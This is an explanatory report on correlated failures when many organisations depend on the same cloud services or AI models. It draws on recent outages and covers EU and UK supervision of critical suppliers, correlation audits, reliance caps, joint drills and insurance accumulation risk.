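Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to other networks, so that traffic for those addresses reaches Cloudflare. When a customer wanted to stop, an employee removed the block by hand. Code Orange was meant to replace risky manual steps like this, so engineers wrote a program to check regularly for blocks awaiting deletion and delete them.

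Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program queried a database for the blocks marked "pending_delete" but left the value of that setting empty. The database software treated this as a request for every block, so the program began to delete them all. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a program making changes by itself.

The program started deleting the blocks gradually at 17:56 UTC. An engineer stopped it at 18:46, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. The slow pace limited the damage only because it gave a person time to intervene. An automatic limit of 1% of the blocks could have stopped the program after about two minutes. Cloudflare said it would add an automatic limit to halt any change that spreads too fast or too widely.

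Stopping the program took 50 minutes, and recovery took more than four hours after that. Many customers could announce their addresses again from Cloudflare's website. About 300 address blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers had to send those settings back to every machine on the network. They couldn't restore an earlier version because the system for saving one was still being built.

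This doesn't make the programme a mistake. An employee who deletes blocks by hand will sometimes delete the wrong one, but is unlikely to delete a thousand by mistake. Cloudflare automated the job before the automatic limit and the saved versions were ready, which made a much larger error possible for a while. A company that makes the same reforms should first build the means to stop and reverse a change.

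To prevent similar bugs, Cloudflare has turned its engineering standards into mandatory rules, and AI agents check all new code against them. This spreads one team's lesson to every other team. But because the same agents review everything, a kind of mistake they miss could get through anywhere in the company.

### Dividing the service into compartments

AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares compartments in computing to the internal walls of a ship's hull, which confine flooding to one section. Each compartment runs its own copy of a service for some of the customers. Cloudflare has divided Workers, the product that runs customers' programs on its network, into such compartments. One serves only free customers, who receive each new version first. Cloudflare released more than 50 changes to Workers in one week in April 2026, so its free customers regularly test software for the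 paying ones. This is easy to defend for websites, but a company that supplied AI to hospitals would find it harder to decide which patients should be exposed to new versions first.

Overlapping compartments can reduce the damage further when one customer causes the failure, for example by sending requests that crash any server that handles them. If eight servers are divided into four separate pairs, such a customer cuts off a quarter of all customers. But eight servers can form 28 overlapping pairs. If the company spreads its customers evenly over these pairs, only 1/28 of them lose both servers, as AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) points out. Another 12/28 lose one server and can use the other. This method doesn't protect against a bad file that the company sends to all eight servers.

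Compartments need spare capacity. If any one of *k* compartments can fail and the others must take over its work, the company needs 1/(*k* − 1) more capacity than it normally uses. That is 100% with two compartments, 50% with three and 25% with five. AWS keeps 50% extra capacity when it runs a service in three zones, which are separate groups of data centres. More compartments require less spare capacity, but engineers must maintain more copies. If the compartments don't pool their data, an AI system in a small group also learns from fewer cases than one in a large network.

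Failures can also spread between zones that are meant to be isolated. When the Google data centre in London lost power in October 2026, the physical damage was confined to one of three zones, but Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers in the other two also had problems. Work redirected from the failed zone overloaded the other zones, and some region-wide services kept sending requests to components that were down.

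AWS illustrates the second problem with a calculation. Suppose one zone in three has a fault that automatic checks don't detect, and a request passes through *N* services, each in a randomly chosen zone. The request avoids the faulty zone with probability (2/3)^*N*, which is 13% for five services. If each service instead calls the next one in its own zone, the probability stays at two thirds. To keep the zones from failing together, AWS also installs new software for its basic computing service in different zones on different days.

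### Fallbacks that have to start

The London data centre had about five minutes of battery power and diesel generators to take over after that. The generators never received the signal to start. Two controllers, one of them a backup, were supposed to send it when the mains failed, but they ran identical logic and used the same sensors. One of the two mains cables was disconnected for repairs. The sensors measured that cable's voltage on the far side of an open switch, where it was still live, so both controllers registered the building as having power. When staff tried to switch the supply remotely, the control system blocked the command because of the same reading. They connected another supply by a different route, but the batteries had run out by then.

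Google has since made the controllers check the switch's position as well as the voltage, and staff practise the emergency procedure twice per shift. Microsoft tests its fallbacks with drills too, and in February 2026 it simulated a complete loss of Azure Front Door. Its critical services moved to other routes without interrupting traffic. Microsoft also advises customers with critical services to arrange their own backup route, because it can't rule out a failure of the shared one.

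For an AI system, the fallback may be a simpler model that uses only local data. A hospital that loses the pooled forecast for antiviral drugs can go back to a forecast from its own patients. In the earlier example, this raises the typical error from 2 courses to 20, which the hospital can probably tolerate for a week. Keeping the local model running all the time costs a little more, but staff then know that it works, and they have a reason to check the pooled forecast before ordering if the two differ by more than about 60 courses.

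### Emergency access and its dangers

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products. When the network failed in November 2025, those products failed too, and some engineers couldn't reach the tools they needed. Only a handful of people could use the emergency route that bypassed the security products. Under Code Orange, Cloudflare set up backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using them.

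Emergency access makes a system less secure. Each extra way in is one an attacker might find, and each extra person with emergency powers can make a serious mistake. Such a mistake caused an earlier Azure Front Door outage on 9 October 2025. The service's protection system had correctly blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers then cleaned up stuck data by hand in a way that bypassed the protection, and the configuration spread. The outage reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now makes manual clean-ups go through the same stages and checks as any other change.

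Microsoft restricted its engineers' powers while Cloudflare extended them, but the two policies are compatible. Emergency access can be broad for inspecting a system and restoring a saved version, and much narrower for releasing anything new. Customers need emergency access as well. On 26 November 2026, the day before Black Friday, a fault stopped some Cloudflare customers from opening the website where they change their settings. The company put a fix in place after about 36 minutes, according to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*, and its network kept delivering pages and blocking attacks throughout. That failure was much smaller than the one a year earlier, though we can't tell from one incident how much of the difference is due to Code Orange.

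### When one source of pooled data is wrong

All of these designs control what a shared service sends out, but a service that pools data from many sources also has to control the data it receives. If nine hospitals each report 10 influenza admissions and a tenth reports 1,000 because of a typing error, the mean is 109, which describes none of the hospitals, while the median is 10.

*Robust aggregation* means combining data so that a few bad values can't move the result far. The simplest method is to take the median, which stays reliable until half the reports are wrong. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

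| Hospitals reporting 1,000 instead of 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 10 |
| 4 | 406 | 10 |
| 5 | 505 | 505 |
| 6 | 604 | 1,000 |

Using the median for protection makes ordinary estimates less precise. If there are many reports and they contain only normally distributed random errors, the median needs about 57% more reports than the mean to be equally accurate. The median can also hide the most important report. If one hospital really has admitted 1,000 people, the median does not reveal the outbreak, so the system should show unusual values to a person rather than silently discard them.

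If each of the ten hospitals independently reports a wrong number 5% of the time, at least five are wrong together only about once in 16,000 rounds. If six of them use the same laboratory software, and that software is wrong 5% of the time, the median is wrong in at least one round in 20, which is no better than asking a single hospital. The result is also misleading, because the four correct hospitals appear to be wrong. Adding a third controller in London and letting the majority decide would have failed in the same way.

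Checking where data came from can help. If the service knows that six reports passed through one laboratory system, it can count them as one. It then has four values of 10 and one of 1,000, so the median is 10 again. But counting six hospitals as one wastes information whenever their software is working. The service also has to find out about the shared software, and hospitals may not know what their suppliers have in common.

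Digital signatures show who sent a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since, which stops an attacker from inventing hundreds of hospitals to outvote the real ones. But correctly signed data can still be wrong. The file that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 came from CrowdStrike, so verifying the sender would not have prevented the crash.

A different kind of measurement can reveal an error that all the sources share. The position of the switch would have shown the London controllers that the live cable was disconnected. For influenza, the service could compare reported admissions with the number of occupied beds, which doesn't depend on the laboratory's software.

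### Federated learning

Hospitals can also train a model together without pooling their patients' records. In *federated learning*, a central server sends each hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages these changes, updates the model and sends the new version to every hospital.

This improves privacy because the records stay where they are. The changes can still reveal something about the records, so hospitals may add further protection. It does much less to prevent correlated failure, because the hospitals end up with one model and a flaw in it reaches all of them.

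Averaging has the same weakness here as in the mean of ten reports, because one hospital that sends a very large change can distort the model for everyone. The server can use a median instead, but then a children's hospital, whose patients really are different, may have almost no influence on the model. It is also harder to check where the data came from, because the server never sees the records that produced each change. The hospitals can still release each new version of the model in stages and keep the previous one.

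## What do current laws and supervisors require of shared suppliers?

Cloudflare and Microsoft decided for themselves how to limit future outages. A bank can ask such a supplier about its safeguards before signing a contract, but it can't easily find out how many competitors depend on the same supplier. The EU and the UK have therefore given financial supervisors the power to examine the most important suppliers directly. By December 2026, the EU had designated 19 suppliers as *critical third parties* and the UK had designated nine. Neither list included a company that only makes AI.

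### Why a bank misses a shared dependence

Suppose fifty banks of equal size use AI models to judge loan applications. Thirty rent supplier A's model and twenty rent supplier B's. Each of the thirty plans to switch to B if A fails, and each has tested its plan successfully. But B has capacity for only five more banks. If A fails, twenty-five banks will have no replacement model, and if B tries to serve all thirty, its existing customers may lose service too.

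Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms can neither see their dependence on a shared supplier from their own position nor fix it with their own controls. Even a bank's list of its own AI suppliers may be incomplete, because AI often comes inside products bought for other purposes.

A bank may also know little about the weaknesses of the models it uses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. The companies between a model's developer and its user may keep known weaknesses confidential, they may not realise they have created a weakness, or the weakness may appear only when the user combines several companies' technology.

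Finance has gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers, partly because its supervisors were already responsible for protecting the whole financial system. Hacker and colleagues trace this responsibility from a 1990 central bankers' report, through a 1998 directive on payment systems, to the EU regulation on systemic risk that followed the 2008 crisis.

Financial firms also adopted AI early. Shelby cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. Foundation models accounted for about a sixth of the uses. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of EU companies outside finance used AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the surveys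 covered different countries and kinds of company.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, it requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services, including services that don't support a critical function. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists cloud computing, software and data analytics among these services. The company that sells two banks their fraud feed would therefore probably appear in both banks' registers.

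The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets then combine the registers. In the example, they would find that thirty banks depend on supplier A. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities next assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, whether firms use it for critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. They notify the suppliers they consider critical, give them a chance to object, and then make a final decision.

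The authorities published their first list of designated suppliers on 18 November 2025. It includes large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of financial software, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it. Other suppliers can apply to join.

One of the three authorities serves as Lead Overseer for each designated supplier. The overseer can audit the supplier, review how it is run, require it to report incidents and possibly inspect its premises, according to Technology's Legal Edge. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists about 30 supervisors for this work from 2026. That is fewer than two per supplier, not counting staff whom national authorities lend to the examination teams.

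When the overseer finds a weakness, it makes a recommendation. Under Article 42 of DORA, the supplier can decline to follow the recommendation if it explains why. Supervisors can then put pressure on the supplier only through its customers. The European Central Bank will tell banks about the risks identified in these recommendations and expects banks to act on them. As a last resort, a national supervisor can order a bank to stop using the service. Such an order is hard to use when a cloud company runs the bank's main systems, because leaving in a hurry could cause the disruption the supervisor wants to prevent.

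Many of the largest suppliers are American, which may further weaken oversight. The DORA third-party list includes some of their EU subsidiaries, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited.

Suppliers cause a third of the ICT failures that DORA is meant to reduce, according to the regulators' first annual report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure doesn't show how often one supplier's fault disrupted several firms at once. The European Central Bank's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of whether banks could keep critical functions running, or restore them, if a cloud supplier could no longer provide its service.

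Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will probably join the list. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable (CNA, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Until then, if a bank rents an AI company's model through a designated cloud company, the overseer can examine the cloud service but not the company that trained the model and decides when to change it.

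At the same event, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. Deadlines would give attackers less time, but they would also leave less time for the staged releases that catch a bad patch.

### The UK's critical third parties

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the British regime. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate after consulting them and the financial regulators (the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority), according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). A supplier qualifies if its failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then set and enforce rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). They can therefore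 give binding instructions, whereas an EU overseer can only make recommendations.

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). They applied to no suppliers for the first 18 months. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury use its powers to designate the AI and cloud companies critical to finance (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

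The government acted on the cloud part of this recommendation. On 10 July, Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, wrote to the committee that the Treasury had designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The committee welcomed this but said that, as financial firms use more AI, the government might need to designate specific AI companies.

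The second group, announced in November, contained no AI companies of that kind either. It consisted of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). BlackRock's inclusion is relevant to AI because other institutions use its Aladdin software to manage investments. A fault in software like this could distort many firms' decisions, whereas a cloud outage mostly stops firms from working.

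Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). They must also keep their financial customers informed during a major incident. These duties cover only services that matter to the whole financial system, and customers remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The law does not limit how many suppliers can be designated, but the government expects the number to stay small.

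Designation didn't prevent the Google Cloud outage of October 2026 or the Microsoft outage of November, both of which affected financial firms. But the British regulators had started work only in July, so they had little time to find a fault in the controls of a backup generator. Supervision may help more after a failure than before it, because a regulator that oversees nine suppliers, unlike a customer of one, can ask the other eight whether they have the same weakness.

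### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to every sector and also uses the term "systemic risk". But Article 3(65) limits the term to risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through the companies that build on a model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

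This threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not how many organisations depend on it. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

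That is below the threshold, so the model could be used to assess every loan application in a country and not be presumed to pose a systemic risk under the Act. Annex XIII of the Act also allows a model to be designated on other grounds, such as the number of businesses that use it. But Hacker and colleagues argue that these grounds are tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models. They add that officials are already considering whether to revise the threshold.

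Hacker and colleagues think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is a better guide to shared dependence than training compute, but it would need adapting for AI models, because a model that fifty banks use to assess loan applications has only fifty direct customers, however many people apply.

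Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has placed extra duties on developers of models classified as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. This can help with shared failures, because a developer that finds a flaw can correct it for every customer. But the Act doesn't require a developer to keep its model running, and it doesn't limit how many banks may rely on one model.

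The Act separately regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including credit scoring. It will require documentation, human oversight and data-quality controls for models of any size. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The credit-scoring category expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so it doesn't cover the two banks' fraud screens.

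### Binding rules and advice

Some of the most direct warnings about shared AI come from bodies that can't make rules. Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Among the features of AI that could make such threats worse, they rank the difficulty of monitoring it first, followed by dependence on a few suppliers and then the widespread use of similar models.

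This order makes sense, because supervisors can't judge whether banks' models are too similar until they know which models the banks use. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore want supervisors to have more staff, better analytical tools and closer cooperation across borders. They also suggest labelling financial products that use AI. In their view, existing rules, including the AI Act, may not do enough about systemic risk because they focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability. According to Shelby, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has reached similar conclusions about dependence on a few suppliers.

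| Measure | Who has to follow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms; designated suppliers must cooperate with their overseer | Binding since January 2025 |
| UK operational resilience rules | UK financial firms | Binding, in full since 2025 |
| UK rules for critical third parties | Nine designated suppliers | Binding from designation |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Developers, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Binding since August 2025 |
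| AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Developers and users | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| European Banking Authority guidelines on non-digital suppliers | Many EU financial firms | Published in September; start date not yet set |
| UK joint statement on advanced AI and cyber attacks, May 2026 | UK financial firms | Restates existing expectations |
| Reports by the two advisory bodies | Nobody | Advice |

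The FCA has said repeatedly that it doesn't intend to write special rules for AI, because the technology changes within months. It applies its existing rules instead. The May 2026 statement warned that advanced AI could already outperform skilled human attackers and told firms to strengthen their defences and oversight of suppliers, but it added no new rules.

The European Banking Authority's new guidelines complement DORA by covering services that aren't digital, but they exclude market information services, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026). A shared feed of market data therefore comes under European supplier rules only if it counts as a digital service under DORA.

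### If the model goes offline

Suppose all fifty banks rent one AI company's model to judge loan applications, and it goes offline for 24 hours. The existing rules suit this event well, at least for the banks. A British bank must identify its important services, set an *impact tolerance* for each (the most disruption it can allow), and show that it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. A bank with a two-day limit for loan decisions can wait for the model to return, but one with a four-hour limit needs another way to decide. DORA similarly requires EU banks to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage the risks from their suppliers.

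Shelby warns that a documented fallback may not be available. He gives the example of a bank that replaces its rule-based payment checks with an AI model and then dismantles the old system.

The AI company has few duties to the financial supervisors, because neither the EU nor the UK has designated a company of its kind. It probably wouldn't have to report the outage under the AI Act either, because the Act counts disruption to critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if the disruption is serious and irreversible.

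### If the model stays online but is wrong

A limit on downtime doesn't cover an update that leaves a lending model running but makes it reject some applicants who would have repaid their loans. Shelby describes such a model as "continuously available and continuously wrong", and he wants banks to set limits on errors as well as on downtime.

British supervisors expect banks to monitor how well their models perform. But Shelby says the staff who check models and the staff who plan for outages rarely share a register, so a bank may know a model is deteriorating without asking which services depend on it.

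A single bank may also have too few cases to notice the effect. Suppose each of the fifty banks receives 400 applications a day and normally refuses 100, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. If the update causes five extra refusals a day at each bank, no bank will see anything unusual that day. Across all fifty banks, the update causes 250 extra refusals, and the standard deviation of the total is about 61. A rise that large would happen by chance less than once a century.

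A supervisor who combined the banks' daily figures could therefore spot the change on the first day, while a single bank would need fifty days of its own figures to be equally sure. The supervisor would still have to rule out other causes, since bad economic news could also increase refusals at every bank. DORA's registers can't provide this warning because they list contracts rather than decisions.

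| Duty | Model offline for a day | Same wrong judgement in fifty banks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks must keep important services running | Applies | Not triggered, because the service is running |
| Banks must report serious technical incidents | Applies if the disruption is large enough | Doubtful |
| Supplier must report to financial supervisors | Only if designated | Doubtful, even if designated |
| Developer must report serious incidents under the AI Act | Most advanced models only, and unlikely for a short outage | Most advanced models only, and only for certain harms, such as violations of fundamental rights |
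| AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Little help with an outage | Apply to credit scoring from December 2027 |

Whether the developer has to report a mistake could depend on the kind of mistake. If the model unlawfully refused members of one ethnic group, this could violate fundamental rights and count as a serious incident. Refusing creditworthy people more or less at random might not count as one, even if it harmed more people.

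### Hospitals, employers and robotaxis

DORA and the British regime protect only the financial system. If a hundred hospitals relied on one model to forecast their drug needs, or a hundred employers used one hiring model, none of those contracts would appear in DORA's registers. General cyber security laws cover some of these organisations. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents. But a model could make the same bad forecast for every hospital without any security incident occurring.

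Robotaxi regulators have dealt directly with failures that stop whole fleets, but mostly after they happen. China, for example, froze new permits after the Wuhan failure. Their rules apply to the companies that run the cars, but an outside company that supplied maps or software to several fleets could create the same kind of shared dependence as a cloud provider used by several banks.

Hospitals may benefit from financial supervision if they share suppliers with banks. If British financial regulators persuade AWS to fix a weakness in a data centre that serves both, the hospitals become safer too. But the regulators' powers cover only the services AWS provides to the financial sector, not products that only hospitals use.

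This gap also matters to banks, because they depend on electricity and telephone networks. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the failure of an AI system running either network could stop digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis.

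## What further safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

A supervisor can see from DORA's registers that thirty banks rent the same lending model, but not whether a rival model would refuse the same applicants. Researchers, insurers and policy institutes have suggested further safeguards, mainly correlation audits, limits on reliance on one model, joint drills, insurance and stricter terms for sharing data. None is yet general law, and some exist only as separate parts that nobody has combined.

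### Correlation audits

In a *correlation audit*, an examiner would run many deployed AI systems on the same cases and report how often they fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers begin by mapping what share of AI agents rely on the same three model providers, the same cloud companies and the same data sources. Nobody tracks this systematically today. The map would show which systems could fail together, but testing would still be needed to measure how often they do.

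Tieman and Markou devised a way to score such a test. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers compare each answer from one model with each answer from another. They leave out the comparisons in which both models are right and count how many of the rest have the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. At least one is wrong on 280 questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 90 of those, or 32%. For independent models, the figure would be about 4%. The two models score 0.30 on a scale where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement.

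The score's baseline allows for popular wrong answers, so the score helps a bank choose the least similar pair but understates the danger to a whole market. If any two of the other models also chose the same wrong answer three quarters of the time when both erred, the score would fall to 0.26, even though the pair would still make 90 identical errors. A supervisor should therefore ask for the number of identical errors as well as the score.

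Accurate systems need a long test because they make few errors. Suppose two fraud screens each misjudge 1% of payments, with an error correlation of 0.3. In a test of 1,000 payments, both would be wrong on only about three, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.5. With 10,000 payments, the examiner could expect about 11 joint errors if the correlation were 0.1 and 51 if it were 0.5.

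The nearest thing to an audit on real records is a preliminary study by Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*. They used job applications that eight American firms received between 2014 and 2018, including 65,000 from people who had applied to several of the firms. They adapted a separate copy of Llama 2, an early Meta model, to each firm's own hiring records. The eight copies tended to wrongly reject the same people. Simpler statistical models of similar accuracy did not. ("Wrongly" here means that the firm had in fact called the applicant back, which doesn't prove that the applicant was good.)

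The unadapted Llama 2 had almost no ability to predict callbacks, and its errors were uncorrelated across firms. An audit that reported only correlation would have ranked it above the adapted models, so audits must also report accuracy.

Choosing the test cases is difficult. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its records can reveal wrongful refusals only if it approves a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If the examiner publishes the test cases, developers can train on them, and the systems may all pass and still fail together on other cases. If the cases stay secret, outsiders can't check the answer key, and mistakes in it can look like errors shared by the systems.

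A financial supervisor could hold the cases for banks. It could send each bank the same invented applications and collect only the decisions, so no bank would have to hand over its model or its customers' records. Hospitals and employers lack an equivalent supervisor. Insurers could also hold the cases, since they often run simulation tests before they cover an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But an insurer may want to keep its results from competitors.

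An auditor's tools can share the faults they are meant to find. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits on three points: the auditor's independence from the company, whether the auditor's tools run on models related to those being audited, and the evidence behind the findings. The audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three.

The strongest objection is that an audit can't find a fault that doesn't exist yet. A test of CrowdStrike's customers on 18 July 2024 would have found their computers working normally. Repeating the audit after every major model update would help catch errors a model has learned, but not a bad file that arrives the morning after the audit. The map of dependence is more useful for such faults because it at least shows how many hospitals would receive the file.

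### Limits on reliance on one model

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends that organisations vary the models, training approaches and instructions behind their AI agents, and check the agents' work by different methods, such as human review or fixed rules. It notes that variety may reduce consistency or efficiency. A regulator could turn this advice into a market-wide rule, for example by barring any one model from judging more than a quarter of a country's loan applications.

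The rule would need to define "different". Counting suppliers wouldn't work if two of them rent the same underlying model. Counting models wouldn't work either, because Krishnan and colleagues' eight separate models still shared errors. Counting only the original developers would solve that problem, but models from different developers also make similar errors. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports that Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even among companies with different providers.

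The best definition would therefore use measured joint errors, so the rule would depend on correlation audits. Compliance would also be unstable, because a bank that met the limit one day could exceed it the next if a supplier it had never dealt with updated a model.

How much a cap would help depends on how different the permitted models really are. Suppose a hundred hospitals use one model that fails one day a year, and harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected. A cap then divides them equally among four models. (The figures are invented, and the harm ignores independent failures that happen to coincide.)

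| Arrangement | Days of failure per hospital | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 10,000 |
| Four equally good models, independent failures | 1 | 2,500 |
| Four equally good models, half of failures common to all | 1 | 6,250 |
| The same half-day in common, but the three new models fail two days a year | 1.75 on average | 8,125 |

In the last row, the cap reduces the expected harm by less than a fifth, and three quarters of the hospitals have twice as many failures as before. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, the cap would increase it by 75%. This increase in failures is the main objection to caps, and the programming studies support it, since no mix of models in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment beat the best single one.

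A milder rule would answer part of the objection by letting every hospital use the best model but capping the share of hospitals without a tested alternative. This would preserve accuracy on ordinary days and shorten outages, but it wouldn't help hospitals notice when the model was wrong.

### Joint drills

The main argument for joint drills, in which several institutions face the same failure at once, is that they can reveal shortages that separate drills would miss. For example, if thirty banks all plan to switch from supplier A to supplier B, practising on the same day would show them that B has room for only five.

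Trout and colleagues want public authorities such as the Bank of England to write formal scenarios for AI catastrophes, with estimates of the losses, a proposal they say echoes the House of Commons Treasury Committee. They point to the US Federal Insurance Office, which each year asks insurers that cover terrorism to calculate what they would lose in one particular attack, and suggest using an attack that involves AI. But calculating losses doesn't test whether anyone would notice the failure or what they would do about it.

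It is hard to find a public drill in which many institutions share a model that stays online but produces wrong results. Microsoft's drills simulated service outages. Other exercises have come closer. In its 2022 cyber stress test, the Bank of England asked firms how they would cope with corrupted payment data. In 2024, the American cyber security agency CISA held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with technology companies.

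For such a drill, an organiser could give fifty banks a month of old loan applications, along with decisions from a copy of their shared model. Starting on a date kept secret from the banks, the copy would refuse a few more creditworthy applicants each day. The organiser would measure how long it took for one bank to suspect a fault, for that bank to warn the others, and for all of them to start deciding without the model. Some banks should receive a month with no fault, so that the organiser can also count false alarms.

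For AI agents, Trout and colleagues recommend a similar technique called chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the rest of the system stops the error from spreading. Large technology companies have long used chaos testing on ordinary software.

The evidence that drills work comes mostly from outages, where staff know that something has broken. People who know they are in a drill also look harder for faults than they normally would. Hiding the date of the fault and running the drill for a month reduce this problem but don't remove it. Planting errors in live decisions would be more realistic, but it would mean refusing loans to real people. Even an artificial drill should expose practical gaps, such as a bank that has no one to call.

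### Why insurers fear many small losses

An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times. *Accumulation risk* is its exposure to many claims from one event. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent. He said it could not absorb a thousand losses at once from a fault at an AI provider.

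Twenty insurers could share a single loss of $400 million by paying $20 million each. But 10,000 simultaneous losses of $1 million would total $10 billion. Each insurer would then have to pay $500 million, and all twenty would need the money at the same time.

The timing of losses matters as well as the total. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the total will almost never exceed $130 million. If instead all the losses come from a shared model that fails once a century, the insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails.

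| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Extra capital needed | $30 million | About $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 5% | $1.5 million | $500 million |
| Premium per company | $10,150 | $60,000 |

The premiums exclude the insurer's expenses and profit. Sharing a model makes the insurance about six times as expensive, even though no company is more likely to suffer a loss.

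Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay for catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though doing so would strain them. By that estimate, a $10 billion loss could in principle be insured. But insurers have set little money aside for AI failures and don't know how many of their customers share a model. More than 90% of their exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI, and nobody has priced that risk.

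### Could insurance discourage shared dependence?

In the example, a company that switched to a model with independent failures would save almost $50,000 a year in premiums. It would have a reason to switch if the other model's extra errors cost it less than that. An operator normally ignores the harm its choice of model can add to a joint failure, and the premium would make it pay for some of that harm.

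Limits and exclusions are cruder safeguards. A limit of $1 million per customer protects an insurer against one large claim, but an insurer with 10,000 customers could still owe $10 billion. The insurer also needs a limit on what it pays for the whole event, and everyone must agree on what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. With AI, insurers might have to decide whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as one event.

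If an insurance policy excludes failures of a supplier's model, the customer bears the loss. This gives the customer a reason to keep a fallback, but it doesn't reward choosing a less popular model if the exclusion applies equally to every supplier.

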